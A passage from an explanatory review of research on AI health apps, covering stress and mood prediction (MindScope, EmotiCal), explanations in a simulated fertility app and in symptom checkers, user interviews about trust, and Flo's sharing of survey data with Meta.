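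Another problem with MindScope's accuracy is that students saw the prediction before they reported their stress. One student recalled wondering about a prediction of high stress and then said they "came to agree" with it. Kim and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the predictions helped students reconstruct hours they remembered only vaguely. But the predictions may also have influenced the answers used to check them, the same problem Zhou and colleagues described for mood forecasts.

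The predictions may have influenced the students' reports. About three quarters of the app's wrong predictions were too low, and the share of "low" stress reports rose from 56.3% before the predictions began to 61.5% afterwards. The students may instead have been a little less stressed, although their scores on a separate stress questionnaire barely changed over those 15 days.

The students did have a realistic idea of how often the app was right. They estimated its accuracy at 60% on average, close to the 63.9% in the records. They had been correcting more than a third of its predictions by hand, and this regular checking probably did more than any explanation to make their estimates realistic.

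### Stress fell before the first prediction

The students filled in the Perceived Stress Scale, which runs from 0 to 40, at the start, after ten days and at the end. Their average score fell by about 3.0 points in the first ten days, before the app had predicted anything. It fell by another 0.7 points in the next 15 days, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Kim and colleagues say the study validated MindScope's effectiveness in reducing stress, but they acknowledge that it had no control group and was not meant as clinical evidence. Students may have joined when they were unusually stressed and then recovered, or their exams may have ended. Logging could also have helped, since the app already let them review their entries in a calendar. Even a later fall in stress would have been hard to attribute to the predictions, because in the second phase the app also suggested short tasks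 such as stretching or texting a friend, and students completed 751 of them.

*Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations* (Neupane, Saha and colleagues, 2024) makes the benefit of logging more plausible. The study followed 122 people for 100 days. When a smartwatch detected signs of possible stress, an app asked them whether they had been stressed and what had caused it. Participants also received new charts of their data every week. Their stress became less intense and less frequent, and many described changing their habits. But this study also followed a single group, so their stress might have fallen anyway.

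*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a stress-support chatbot that drew on data from a smart ring. Over four weeks, stress fell by 14.2% among its users and by 3.6% among people whose chatbot remembered only past conversations, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Without the comparison group, the 14.2% fall would have looked like a clear success. The two groups of 30 may also have differed from the start, because people's group depended partly on which flyer they had answered, and only one flyer offered a ring.

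An app can also lower average stress while some users say it makes them more stressed. *A randomized controlled trial into the effectiveness of a mobile health application* (2025) tested a stress-management app for autistic adults. Perceived stress fell more among people given the app than among those on a waiting list, but 43% of the people given the app said it had increased their stress. Some of them may have found it annoying but useful overall, while others may have been better off without it.

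### How EmotiCal forecast mood

*What Does All This Data Mean for My Future Mood?* (Hollis, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) describes EmotiCal, an app designed to help users prevent bad moods. Users rated their mood from −3 to +3 at least twice a day. They then selected influences on it from 14 options, such as sleep, exercise or time with a particular friend, and rated each from −2 to +2. After two weeks, the app displayed a graph of their mood for the past two days, the current day and the next two.

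The app made its forecasts in two steps. A time-series model known as ARIMA extrapolated the user's mood from recent ratings and from its own recent errors. This gave the forecast for a day on which the user planned nothing new. A separate linear regression estimated how much each activity mattered to that user:

mood = starting value + (weight of sleep × its rating) + (weight of exercise × its rating) + …

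When a user planned an activity, the app multiplied the activity's weight by the user's average past rating of it. For example, if exercise had a weight of 0.4 and an average rating of 1.5, planning a run would raise the forecast by 0.6 points.

These gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.7 points. Hollis and colleagues worried that tiny gains would discourage users and extreme ones would seem unbelievable, so they rescaled the gains for display. A user whose data suggested that exercise hardly mattered could therefore see a noticeable gain on the graph after planning a run. The graph was partly a forecast and partly a means of persuasion, and users could not tell how much of the displayed gain came from their data.

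The regression explained half the variation in users' moods, with an average error of 0.64 points, and Hollis and colleagues describe this accuracy as good. But it used users' ratings of what had influenced their mood, made at the same time as they rated the mood itself. When someone who feels cheerful credits a run, that rating already contains most of the information needed to estimate their mood. The forecasts of future mood were off by 1.13 points on average.

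Hollis and colleagues do not compare the forecasts with a constant guess, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If a regression explains half the variance, the typical error without it is larger by a factor of 1/√0.5. Guessing each user's average mood every time would therefore have missed by about

0.64 / √(1 − 0.50) = 0.9 points.

This is less than the forecasts' error. The comparison favours the constant guess because the average comes from the same entries it is checked against, while the forecasts were for days still to come. EmotiCal also gave users a reason to change the outcomes it predicted. If a forecast of a dull Thursday leads someone to arrange an enjoyable dinner with friends, the forecast will be wrong because the app helped. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of such an app, so the trial had to test whether people felt better.

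### What the forecasts did for users

Hollis and colleagues randomly divided 36 people between two versions of EmotiCal. Both groups logged for three weeks, but only one group saw forecasts and suggested activities in the third week. Another 24 people, recruited separately, only filled in questionnaires.

| Group | Average mood in weeks 1 and 2 | Average mood in week 3 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
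| Forecasts and suggestions in week 3 | 0.55 | 1.04 | +0.50 |
| Logging only | 0.84 | 0.79 | −0.06 |

The difference in mood change between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but about half of it arose because the forecast group started lower, and low moods tend to rise anyway. The starting difference was not significant and may be due to chance, but with 36 people, chance can affect the results a lot.

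The researchers also left out people who made too few entries or none in the last week. This could have removed users who gave up because they disliked the forecasts, but probably not many. The 32 people left out averaged fewer than nine entries, so most must have stopped before the forecasts began.

A standard questionnaire about positive and negative emotions over the past week showed no difference between the groups. Hollis and colleagues suggest that it was not sensitive enough and point out that it has no direct questions about happiness or sadness. Alternatively, the forecasts may have influenced people's ratings in the app more than their feelings. One user said that the graph "made me try to be as positive as possible", which might mean that their mood improved or only that they gave higher ratings.

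The trial also tested forecasts and suggestions together, so it can't show which of them helped. Several results point to the suggestions. On a seven-point scale, users rated the helpfulness of planning activities at 5.1, but rated how much they examined the forecasts at only 2.1. Half of the suggested activities came from the regression, and the researchers chose the others by hand to suit each user's psychological needs. People who planned more of the hand-picked activities reported more success in improving their mood, but there was no such link for activities from the regression. Users of an earlier version, which suggested only activities from their own records, had complained that the advice was obvious.

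Users still rated the forecasts fairly accurate, at 4.95 out of 7. One didn't realise at first that the graph contained a prediction, but thought it was "right on". Another was unsure of its accuracy but found it fun and said it "gave me optimism". These users seem to have treated the forecast as encouragement, for which it didn't need to be very accurate. They were not deferring to the app as some people deferred to false readings.

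People who thought the forecasts were accurate also tended to report doing more to improve their mood, but this link was weak and not statistically significant (r = 0.40, p = 0.068). The effect could also run the other way, since people whose plans worked out would have had more reason to believe the graph. Although people were enthusiastic about planning, half of those who answered the final survey had carried out less than half of their plans.

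### What newer field trials add

*Personalized machine learning guided intervention for optimizing lifestyle behaviors in depression* (2026) describes a close successor to EmotiCal, in a pilot planned for 50 people. Participants log their mood and habits up to four times a day until they have made 60 entries, and a personal model then guides changes to their habits. Earlier comparisons had found that predictions were not significantly more accurate with 120 entries than with 60. If this holds for other apps, they could ask for less logging after a few weeks. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether personal predictions work better than ordinary advice to sleep and exercise more.

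Wearables now allow forecasts without any logging. *AdaptStress* (Wang, Lamoth and Wilhelm, 2026) used 10 to 15 weeks of data from 16 people's Garmin watches to forecast stress up to seven days ahead. Sleep was the most consistent predictor, but the same measurement could raise the forecast for one person and lower it for another. This supports giving each user a personal explanation instead of a general rule about walking or sleep, although with only 16 people, some of these opposite effects may be due to chance.

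The "stress" in this study is Garmin's score, which the company calculates mainly from heart rate and its variability. The model therefore forecasts what the watch will show, and could do so perfectly but still be wrong about how the wearer feels. Using such a score avoids the problem of predictions influencing what users report, but only because it leaves out their reports. Wang and colleagues emphasise comparisons with other neural networks, but beating those does not show that a model predicts better than simply using each person's average.

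Kim and colleagues suggested that apps could explain a prediction by telling users what would have to change for a different result, and *TrustmeWatcher* does this. The user picks a target score, and the app reallocates the past hour among activities such as communication and writing, in five-minute steps, to find the split that would bring the model's estimate closest to the target. This is more concrete than a list of important features, but it also looks more like advice. If the app suggests ten minutes less email, the model's estimate would improve, but the user might feel no better if the emails were a result of a bad day. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested how users understand these explanations.

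In *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights* (Brown, Moon and colleagues, 2026), users did more of the interpretation themselves. Seven students wore Garmin watches for four weeks and tagged 269 activities and events. A web page displayed these tags over their heart rate and stress scores. One student noticed that their stress was highest before meetings and fell once the meetings began, and decided to try positive self-talk beforehand. This goes further than MindScope's categories because the students supplied the context themselves, so the page could not show them false information about what they had done.

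Students could still misread the graphs. Garmin's stress scores fell by 10 to 14 points on average around deliberate rest. Brown and colleagues describe this as an effect of resting, but people tend to rest when they are tense, and tension often passes by itself. To find out whether rest helps, a student could flip a coin on tense afternoons to decide between resting and carrying on, then compare the two sets of afternoons. Brown and colleagues mention an app, TummyTrials, that already helps people with irritable bowel syndrome run randomised tests of suspect foods.

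## Explanations shown to first-time users: a fertility app and symptom checkers

The students who tried MindScope read its explanations for days and could compare them with what they remembered doing. Many people have no past predictions to go by when they see an explanation. They may be deciding from an app store page whether to install a period tracker, or checking a symptom with a chatbot they will use once. They can judge only the app's description and any reasons it gives.

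### What apps tell people about their AI

App descriptions often leave people to work out for themselves what the AI does. *Analyzing Description, User Understanding and Expectations of AI in Mobile Health Applications* examined the descriptions and user reviews of 40 popular health apps that advertised AI. The apps used AI to recommend, converse, recognise and predict. Reviewers wanted conversational features to seem human and recognition and prediction to be accurate. When a description did not explain the AI adequately, reviewers tried to find out how it worked and how well it performed.

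Such reviews show what some users expect, but not how many expect it, since most people never write one. Mohajeri and Cheng (2022), in *Inconsistent Performance*, analysed 120 reviews of six smart health apps for a similar purpose. They argue that many of these apps fall short of their promises because the user experience is poor.

Symptom checkers usually give some reason for their results. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) looked at ten commercial chatbot symptom checkers in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*. The explanation was typically a single sentence that either named the one or two symptoms that had counted most towards the result or stated how many people with the same symptoms had received the same diagnosis. Users could not choose which kind they got.

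### One fertility app, described in three ways

Costa Figueiredo, Ankrah and colleagues (2023), in *Powered by AI*, tested how app descriptions affect what people expect. In June 2022 they recruited 298 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed them a simulated fertility app called Kaya. Participants spent about six minutes reading a store page, entering made-up data and looking at a calendar and a temperature graph. All of them had periods or had had them in the past. They were new to Kaya, but 62% had tried a period tracker before.

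Each person used one of three versions, which a computer assigned at random:

- The plain version (98 people) described the app's features without mentioning AI.
- The version with AI terms (91 people) added "smart algorithms", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" to the same text.
- The explained version (109 people) kept those terms and also told people which data the app used and how it started making predictions. Its calendar showed uncertainty, with shading around the day of ovulation and dashed lines around the fertile window. The other two calendars marked a single ovulation day.

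Participants rated their version on seven-point scales, then saw the store page of another version and compared the two.

Although no version gave a figure for accuracy, participants expected the version with AI terms to predict ovulation and the fertile window more accurately than the plain version (p = 0.007). The evidence for this difference was weaker for period dates (p = 0.061). Participants expected the explained version to be more accurate than the plain one both for period dates and for ovulation and the fertile window.

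These effects were small. The version accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings, while the order people saw the versions in accounted for 7–8%, because they tended to give lower ratings to the one they saw second. The paper reports the differences between versions as points on the seven-point scale, but they are coefficients from an ordinal regression, which normally describe odds. If they describe odds here, and 50% of people gave the plain version a high rating for predicting ovulation, about 64% would give a high rating to the version with AI terms and 71% to the explained version.

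Some participants explained why they expected more from AI. One called it "scientific", and another thought that "things powered by AI are generally pretty accurate". A third had used several accurate period trackers that did not advertise AI and concluded that Kaya would be even better, though that experience could equally have suggested that a tracker doesn't need AI to be accurate. The study took place five months before ChatGPT came out, and only about one in five participants said they had used a system with AI. People who now use AI every day may react differently to the same words.

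The preference for the explained version is easier to defend. Period trackers rarely predicted the exact day of ovulation in the test by Worsfold and colleagues, and a calendar that shades several days will contain the true date more often than one that marks a single day. Participants may therefore have been right to expect more from the shaded calendar. But the explained version differed from the others in several ways, so we can't tell from the study whether people responded to the shading, the list of data or the longer text.

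### Trust depended on what was at stake

Costa Figueiredo and colleagues also asked people how likely they would be to trust Kaya for their own main goal. They compared the versions separately for each goal and left out five people who had other goals.

| Main goal | People | Difference in trust between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking periods | 198 | Not significant (p = 0.47) |
| Trying to conceive | 43 | Not significant (p = 0.15) |
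| Avoiding pregnancy | 52 | Significant (p = 0.018) |

Among people who wanted to avoid pregnancy, those who used the version of Kaya with AI terms trusted it more than those who used the plain version. Those who used the version with explanations also trusted it more than the plain-version group, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061).

With 52 people split across three versions, each group had only about 17. Running three separate tests also gives about a 14% chance of at least one significant result when no real difference exists, and correcting for this would raise the p-value from 0.018 to about 0.055. The group trying to conceive was even smaller, so the study could easily have missed a real difference there. The study is therefore only weak evidence that AI terms matter more when the stakes are high.

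Even the people who rated Kaya as more trustworthy generally said they would not use it as their only contraception. One participant wrote, "I would never trust an app for that", and another would use Kaya only "in addition to other methods". These comments are consistent with the ratings, because a description may raise someone's trust from very low to fairly low without changing what they would do.

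Participants mostly explained their trust by what would happen if the app failed. One wrote that a mistake in tracking periods was harmless, but ruled out using Kaya for birth control. Another thought a wrong period date was "no big deal" but would not base contraception on an app that was "not always going to be completely accurate". The app predicts the same fertile days whether someone wants to conceive or avoid pregnancy, so its accuracy is the same for both. Costa Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that the consequences of failure mattered more for trust than expected accuracy did.

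This conclusion rests on people's written reasons, since the researchers did not vary the stakes themselves. But the reasoning is sound. Suppose an app gets the fertile window right in 95% of cycles and its errors are independent. Over the 13 cycles in a year, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95¹³ = 0.49.

An app that most people would call accurate would therefore make a mistake in about half of all years. That would hardly bother someone who tracks periods, but someone who relies on the app alone for contraception could become pregnant. People can therefore expect Kaya to be accurate and still refuse to depend on it without contradicting themselves.

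Participants were less cautious about predictions used for trying to conceive. Several saw little harm in a wrong one, because the worst outcome would be no pregnancy. Most were imagining this situation, since 79% of the sample had never tried to conceive. Costa Figueiredo and colleagues object that failed attempts can be heartbreaking, and an app that marks the wrong days could add months of trying. People who don't know about these harms can't judge how much to trust the app.

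### Why some people found the plain version warmer

Participants were divided when they compared the plain version with the one that had AI terms. Some found the plain version "warmer", "more user-friendly" or "more personalized and humanistic". Others found the AI terms impersonal, pretentious or clinical. One participant felt safer believing that they controlled the app, "not some nameless AI tech".

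Part of the preference came from several participants' assumption that the plain version would use only their own entries, while AI would make a general prediction from other people's. This was not in Kaya's descriptions, though the plain wording may have encouraged the assumption, as Costa Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge. Whether an app uses AI is separate from whether it uses other people's data. MindScope's models used only each student's own data, while a simple calendar app can base a new user's first predictions on a population average.

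People expected the version with AI terms to be more accurate than the plain one, but they were not significantly more willing to download it, perhaps because of these mixed feelings. They were more willing to download the explained version than either of the others. When they compared it with the plain version, many valued knowing how the app would reach its results and what it would need from them. The explained version contained the same AI terms, so people were probably put off less by the terms than by not being told what they meant.

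Participants' privacy worries were mostly unrelated to AI. The study coincided with the US Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, and nearly half the participants said the decision had affected how they saw fertility apps. Some feared their records could be used against them in court. All three versions of the app promised to keep data on the user's phone. This makes the versions easier to compare, but it also means participants were judging a more private app than most real ones.

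### What users of symptom checkers want explained

It can be harder to see why a symptom checker asks a question than why a period tracker does. Someone with a headache, for example, may have no idea why it asks about their jaw. For *Exploring and Promoting Diagnostic Transparency and Explainability in Online Symptom Checkers* (2021), Tsai, You and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had used symptom checkers. Many found the questions confusing and couldn't tell which of their answers had led to the result. Penn State's *Explanations in online symptom checkers could improve user trust* quotes a participant who complained that a chatbot gave only statistics about a possible cause. This person wanted to know "which question it asked, and which answers I gave" to produce the diagnosis.

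Tsai and colleagues then built a symptom checker for COVID-19 with three kinds of explanation. One gave a reason after each question, one summarised the user's answers, and one showed a patient who had given the same answers and received the same recommendation. In a laboratory study with 20 people, the explanations improved several aspects of the user experience. According to Penn State, they also made people more confident that the checker was accurate.

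The reasons given after each question address the confusion found in the interviews, and the summary lets users spot an answer they entered wrongly. The example of a matching patient is much less useful. A program that follows fixed rules always gives the same recommendation for the same answers, so the example shows that the program is consistent, not that it is right. If this kind of explanation also raised users' confidence, they were relying on it more than they should have.

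### Two headaches and four explanations

In a larger comparison of explanation types, Woodcock and colleagues showed 750 people in the United Kingdom a three-minute video of a chatbot consultation about a headache. The chatbot diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. Each person saw one of four endings. The participants were healthy and judged someone else's symptoms, because testing an imperfect symptom checker on sick people could have harmed them.

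| Type of explanation | For migraine | For temporal arteritis |
|---|---|---|
| Main symptoms | Slow onset of the headache, and nausea | Severe pain at the temples, and a painful scalp and jaw |
| Number of similar cases | 8,217 people with these symptoms had the diagnosis | The same number |
| What would have changed the result | Without nausea, the suggestion would have been a tension headache | Without scalp and jaw pain, it would have been migraine |
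| None | – | – |

Philosophers and psychologists have argued that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Woodcock and colleagues therefore expected people to prefer the explanation that named a different diagnosis and what would have led to it.

The results did not support this. Participants answered 12 questions, including whether they believed and understood the explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference to their answers for migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). Giving no explanation was not clearly worse than giving one. Woodcock and colleagues call the arteritis result marginally significant and conclude that the type of explanation affects trust when the illness is less well known, which is more than their data support. The study could still have missed small effects, because the researchers had aimed for 200 people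 per type of explanation, but dividing them by illness left only about 94 in each group.

The illness mattered more. Among people who received no explanation, those who saw the migraine video reported understanding the result better than those who saw the arteritis video, by nearly half a standard deviation. When the chatbot named the main symptoms, people tended to have more faith in the arteritis diagnosis than in the migraine diagnosis, although the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.053). Woodcock and colleagues suggest that this is because the scalp and jaw pain of arteritis are distinctive, whereas many illnesses cause the headaches and nausea of migraine. That would be a sensible reason for greater faith, because an unusual symptom rules out more alternatives.

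The researchers attribute the differences between illnesses mainly to what participants already knew. They did not measure this knowledge but assumed that people know more about common illnesses. The two videos also differed in how alarming they were. About 90% of participants considered temporal arteritis at least moderately serious, compared with 30% for migraine.

Participants' comments suggest why the explanations achieved so little. Of the 195 people who left comments, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed something more serious. Someone who suspects a stroke needs to know why it isn't one, and learns little from hearing that the diagnosis would have been migraine if the patient's jaw did not hurt. A symptom checker could ask which illness the user is worried about and explain the evidence against it.

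### Letting people ask

*Interactivity improves transparency, deepens trust in AI symptom checkers* (Swayne, 2022) describes an experiment in which Yuan Sun and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State gave each of 152 people one of three chatbots that assessed anxiety. One answered the user's questions, one provided a fixed page of explanation, and one explained nothing. People who could ask questions found their chatbot more transparent and trustworthy than the other two groups found theirs. They also did better than readers of the fixed page on a five-question quiz about how the chatbot assessed anxiety.

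This experiment is unusually helpful because it used a quiz to test what people had learned, as well as measuring how they felt. But the reason for the better scores is uncertain. Swayne describes the fixed page as explaining anxiety in general. If it contained less about the assessment than the conversation did, its readers had less chance of learning the quiz answers. Someone can also understand how a chatbot adds up a user's answers about anxiety without knowing how often its diagnosis is right.

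### Real symptoms and real apps in Bangladesh

Participants in these experiments mostly dealt with prototypes or other people's symptoms. In *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 137 people in Bangladesh instead used Ada, WebMD or Symptomate, all commercial apps, to check a real health concern of their own. They read a plain description of what it means for an app to explain its recommendations, then rated how well theirs did so. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5.

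Ratings did not differ significantly between the apps, although the researchers had judged Ada's reasoning the most open and WebMD's the least. If about 46 people used each app, the study could have missed a difference of a third of a point. Features that experts count as explanation may also make little impression on first-time users, who made up about half of the participants. In their comments, however, participants found the chatbots in Ada and Symptomate more engaging and transparent than WebMD's lists.

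Many still felt something was missing. One participant wrote that the app "didn't explain how or why it arrived at this conclusion". Others asked for the studies or sources behind a recommendation, or for a live chat with a doctor who could check it. Most were willing to use the apps for early guidance but wanted a doctor to make the final decision. One said, "The app identified my problem correctly", but without an earlier diagnosis, this person could only judge whether the answer sounded right.

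Islam and colleagues found that people who had completed an undergraduate degree gave lower ratings than current students. They suggest that a degree makes people more critical, but this is doubtful because that group had only 14 people, and the 13 participants with postgraduate education gave higher ratings than current students. The paper also uses the same ratings to measure both explanation and trust, so it can't show whether good explanations led people to trust an app.

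The sample was also narrow. Two thirds of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and all knew English because the apps had no Bangla version. Bangladesh has about five doctors per 10,000 people, and most of those doctors are in cities. It is reasonable to want a doctor to confirm the result, but this may be hardest for the people who most need an app's advice.

### Does the explanation inform or persuade?

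An explanation that raises people's confidence equally in good and bad results persuades them without informing them, because it doesn't help them tell the two apart. Companies have a motive to persuade users. Woodcock and colleagues write that a symptom checker's explanation is meant to create enough trust for people to follow its advice, while users want to know what is causing their symptoms. An explanation can serve both aims only when the advice is good.

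The explanation that cited 8,217 similar cases illustrates the difference. The researchers chose a large number because people in a pilot study had taken smaller ones as a sign of less advanced AI. The number sounds like evidence, but it means little without the total number of people who had those symptoms. If 10,000 people had them, 82% received the diagnosis, but if a million did, fewer than 1% received it.

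One can reply that people are right to reward openness even without an accuracy figure. A company that tells users which data it uses and how uncertain its forecasts are makes claims that others can check. It may also be more likely to have a good product. How much an explanation should raise someone's confidence depends on how much more often accurate apps provide one:

odds that the app is accurate, after seeing an explanation = odds before × (share of accurate apps that explain / share of inaccurate apps that explain).

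Suppose half of all apps are accurate, and 60% of the accurate ones include an explanation but only 30% of the others do. An app with an explanation then has a 67% chance of being accurate, compared with 50% for apps overall. But if companies learn that explanations increase downloads and all of them add one, an explanation is no longer a sign of accuracy. This has probably already happened with AI terms, since any company can add them to a store page at no cost.

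Even when every app explains its predictions, the content of an explanation can still be useful. A person with irregular cycles who reads that an app assumes a 28-day cycle can decide not to use it. This works only if the explanation is true and the reader understands what follows from it. Costa Figueiredo and colleagues warn that people may accept empty explanations, and that companies could design explanations to manipulate users. They also cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not they were correct. The coloured words in the emotion meter had a similar effect on people who thought their result was wrong.

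None of the experiments with Kaya or the symptom checkers tested whether explanations helped people recognise mistakes. Kaya made no real predictions, and a doctor had checked that the diagnoses in the headache videos were plausible. Researchers could add videos in which the chatbot reaches a wrong diagnosis, and show each video with and without an explanation. Suppose people rate their trust in both the right and the wrong diagnosis at 4 out of 7 without an explanation. An explanation that raised both ratings to 5 would have increased trust without helping people recognise the mistake. If it instead raised the rating for the right diagnosis to 5 and lowered the other to 2, it would have helped them distinguish between the two.

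## What app users want to know: twenty-one interviews in the United States

In the experiments with Kaya and the symptom checkers, the researchers chose which explanations people saw. Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, asked users what they wanted to know. They recruited through the website of Stanford University's psychiatry department and interviewed 21 people over Zoom in August and September 2022. The participants, 15 of them women, were aged 20 to 36 and had used apps such as Apple Health, Headspace, Calm and Flo.

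The interviews lasted 75 minutes on average, three times as long as those by Zhou and colleagues. Between the opening and closing questions, participants watched two videos about AI tools for looking after employees' health, because some might never have seen AI in a health app. The researchers labelled the transcripts with 37 codes, but the paper covers only the 18 about health apps in general and leaves the rest, mostly about the workplace, for later publications. Those left for later include "trust in the tool" and "data security and privacy", which came up in 20 and 18 of the 21 interviews, so the paper probably leaves out some of what participants said about trust.

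The interviews ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Ryan and colleagues list as a limitation of the study. Participants mostly talked about AI as a hidden calculation that produces a recommendation, and few could have asked an AI system to explain its output. Their views on how much explanation they need, and on whether AI can deal with feelings, may therefore be out of date. Their views on companies and personal data depend less on the technology.

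### Which data, and where they go

Many participants did not need to know how an app reached a result, but they wanted to know which of their data it collected and used, and who else would get the data. P105 was not interested in which factors "weigh a little bit more than the other", and P126 did not care about the exact reasoning as long as the recommendations didn't seem ridiculous. P101 said that knowing what the app took into account would bring "some peace of mind", and P111 wanted to know who the "end user" of the data was.

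The paper doesn't report how many people held this view, but it quotes ten of the 21 saying something similar. Explainability came up in 20 interviews, but that figure includes everyone who discussed the topic, whatever they thought about it.

Questions about which data an app uses overlap with questions about how it works. When MindScope showed students that sleep or social activity had mattered most, it both named the data and explained the prediction. P097 wanted to know which behaviours and responses had produced a result and what each was for, which would largely explain it. P097 also accepted a "black box", a system whose reasoning nobody can see, only if its developers had trained it on a large and diverse sample.

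Most MindScope students preferred the most detailed explanations, which seems to contradict Ryan and colleagues' findings. However, those details described the students' own behaviour, not how the model worked. The students had also tried the app with and without explanations, while Ryan's participants were answering a general question and may not have missed explanations they had never had.

"Which data" can also mean either the data used to make a prediction or all the data the company receives. A period tracker may calculate its dates only from logged periods but also store entries about moods and sex. A list of the data used in the prediction would leave those entries out, so someone worried about privacy needs a list of everything the company receives.

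### Does a reasonable result deserve trust?

Participants relied on whether a result seemed sensible rather than on an explanation. P104 said, "If the conclusion isn't outrageous and I think it's useful, I'll do it." This check takes no technical knowledge and catches absurd results, such as a period forecast for three days after the last one ended. It is also good enough when little is at stake, such as when following a mistaken suggestion to take a walk would waste half an hour.

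But it does not catch plausible errors. An ovulation date four days too early looks just like a correct one, and many users found the random emotion meter convincing. How much the test helps depends on how many errors look wrong. Take an app that is right 80% of the time, and a user who finds 95% of its correct results reasonable:

share of accepted results that are correct = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × share of errors that look reasonable).

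If one in ten errors looks reasonable to the user, 97% of the results they accept are correct. If seven in ten do, only 84% are correct, which is hardly better than accepting everything, and 40% of the results they reject are correct.

The results people reject as unreasonable may be the most valuable, since people learn little from a prediction they could have made themselves. What seems reasonable also depends on what they already believe. Someone who thinks a normal menstrual cycle lasts 28 days may dismiss an accurate forecast based on her own 35-day cycles.

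Three participants excused the lack of an explanation by comparing AI with human intuition. P114 couldn't "completely blame the AI", because people can't always explain their own thinking either. P115 felt some empathy for a system that can't show where its suggestion comes from, and would probably trust it. Ryan and colleagues believe nobody had documented this comparison among health-app users before.

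The comparison is a weak reason for trust. An experienced nurse's hunch deserves attention because the nurse has seen many patients and learned which ones turned out to be ill. An app deserves the same trust only if someone has checked its results. The comparison also rests on the assumption that apps are opaque because their reasoning is complex. P130 expected the process to be "too complicated to be explained". That may be true of a neural network, but Clue describes its period forecast in a few lines on a help page. Users who blame complexity may be excusing companies that choose not to explain their predictions.

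### More scepticism about moods than about bodies

Several participants were more sceptical of predictions and advice about mental health than about physical health. P101 described physical health as "more quantitative" and questioned suggestions about it less. P118 doubted that AI could predict when people would have an episode of sadness or happiness. P101 wanted mental health apps to account for more factors and to let users customise them.

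Ryan and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which keen users of mental health chatbots reported high trust. They suggest that people with less experience are more hesitant. The findings may also differ because people who distrust such chatbots rarely become keen users.

The scepticism about moods fits the evidence from MindScope and EmotiCal, whose predictions were little or no better than a constant guess. Questioning physical advice less, as P101 did, is riskier, because apps can get physical predictions wrong too. The apps that Worsfold and colleagues tested, for example, usually got the date of ovulation wrong.

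Some features, such as a stress score based on a watch's heart rate reading, don't fit either category. Someone who trusts the reading may also trust the score, although the score is a claim about how they feel.

Some objections had nothing to do with accuracy. P101 wanted to look after their health by choice, and said that being told what to do made them feel like a robot. P130 thought AI should support people's own efforts without taking over. But P096 and P117 spoke of "blind trust" in apps to manage parts of their health.

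### Doctors, regulators and large companies

Endorsements from doctors or regulators made participants more willing to trust an app and share data with it. P096 had used a tracking method approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and wanted AI health recommendations to face the same scrutiny as drugs. P114 said that if a therapist recommended an app and it helped, "I don't think I'd question the data that is being collected".

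A therapist may know whether an app has helped other patients, but can rarely see which companies receive data from it. Drug regulators likewise mainly check whether a product is safe and works before approving it. P114 would therefore stop asking about data after a recommendation from someone who probably couldn't say where the data goes.

Participants disagreed about large technology companies. P127 would feel safe with "a reliable company like Google". P131 found it paradoxical to prefer Amazon to an unknown firm, but thought a large company would better protect data from outsiders. P106 distrusted mental health apps that seemed to put profit first.

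P114 held both views, describing large companies as reputable and reliable but complaining that companies use people's data for "selfish gain". These views are compatible because a large company may be better at keeping hackers out but also has more ways to profit from the data.

### Accepting data collection without liking it

Most of the participants quoted on data collection disliked it but saw no way to avoid it, an attitude researchers have called "digital resignation" and "privacy cynicism". P105 believed that companies already had everything. P097 called sharing data "unavoidable" and cared in theory about who bought their data, but didn't know what their apps collected. P130 expected nothing worse than advertising but still objected on principle. Ryan and colleagues suggest that young adults may be especially used to giving up privacy, but they interviewed no older people for comparison.

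People can be resigned to sharing their data and still care about it. Some of the European users whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed held back entries they didn't want a company to have. But holding back entries protects only what people would type in themselves, and an app can also pass on information about the phone or the estimates it makes about the user.

Participants admitted skipping terms and conditions, and suggested bullet points, a website for questions or a video that users can't skip. One participant, P106, offered the interview's own consent procedure as a model, in which the researcher had gone through an intimidating document and pointed out what mattered. Ryan and colleagues support short summaries of risks and benefits, and cite research in which people understood a shorter consent form better. But a summary helps only if it is true, and regulators have accused the company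 behind one of the apps these participants used of breaking its privacy promises.

### What Flo's app sent to Meta

In January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Flo had promised to keep health data private and use them only to provide its services, but had disclosed health data from millions of users to marketing and analytics firms, including divisions of Facebook and Google. The FTC finalised a settlement that June. It requires Flo to get users' consent before sharing their health information and to have its privacy practices independently reviewed. Flo also had to notify affected users and tell the recipients to destroy the data.

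A later class action by Flo users produced more detail. The *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the trial evidence on how information reached Meta, Facebook's parent company. Flo had built Facebook's software development kit into its app. Developers use this package of ready-made code to measure how people use an app and to improve advertising campaigns.

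New users had to complete a survey before they could use Flo. Each time someone tapped "Next", the app's code logged the question and a version of the answer, then called Facebook's code, which sent the information to Meta. This took microseconds, and users saw no sign of it. Serge Egelman, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who testified for the users, traced this by examining the code and recording the data the app sent.

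| What the user did | What Meta received |
|---|---|
| Chose a goal, such as getting pregnant or tracking her cycle | The goal |
| Entered the date of her last period, or "I don't know" | Whether she knew the date, but not the date itself |
| Entered the usual length of her period and cycle | Whether she knew each length, but not the number of days |
| Entered her year of birth | Her age and age range |
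| Reached the main calendar | Flo's estimate of her cycle day and stage, such as day 16, after the fertile window, or that she was pregnant |
| Nothing more | Identifiers that could link the data to her phone or Facebook profile |

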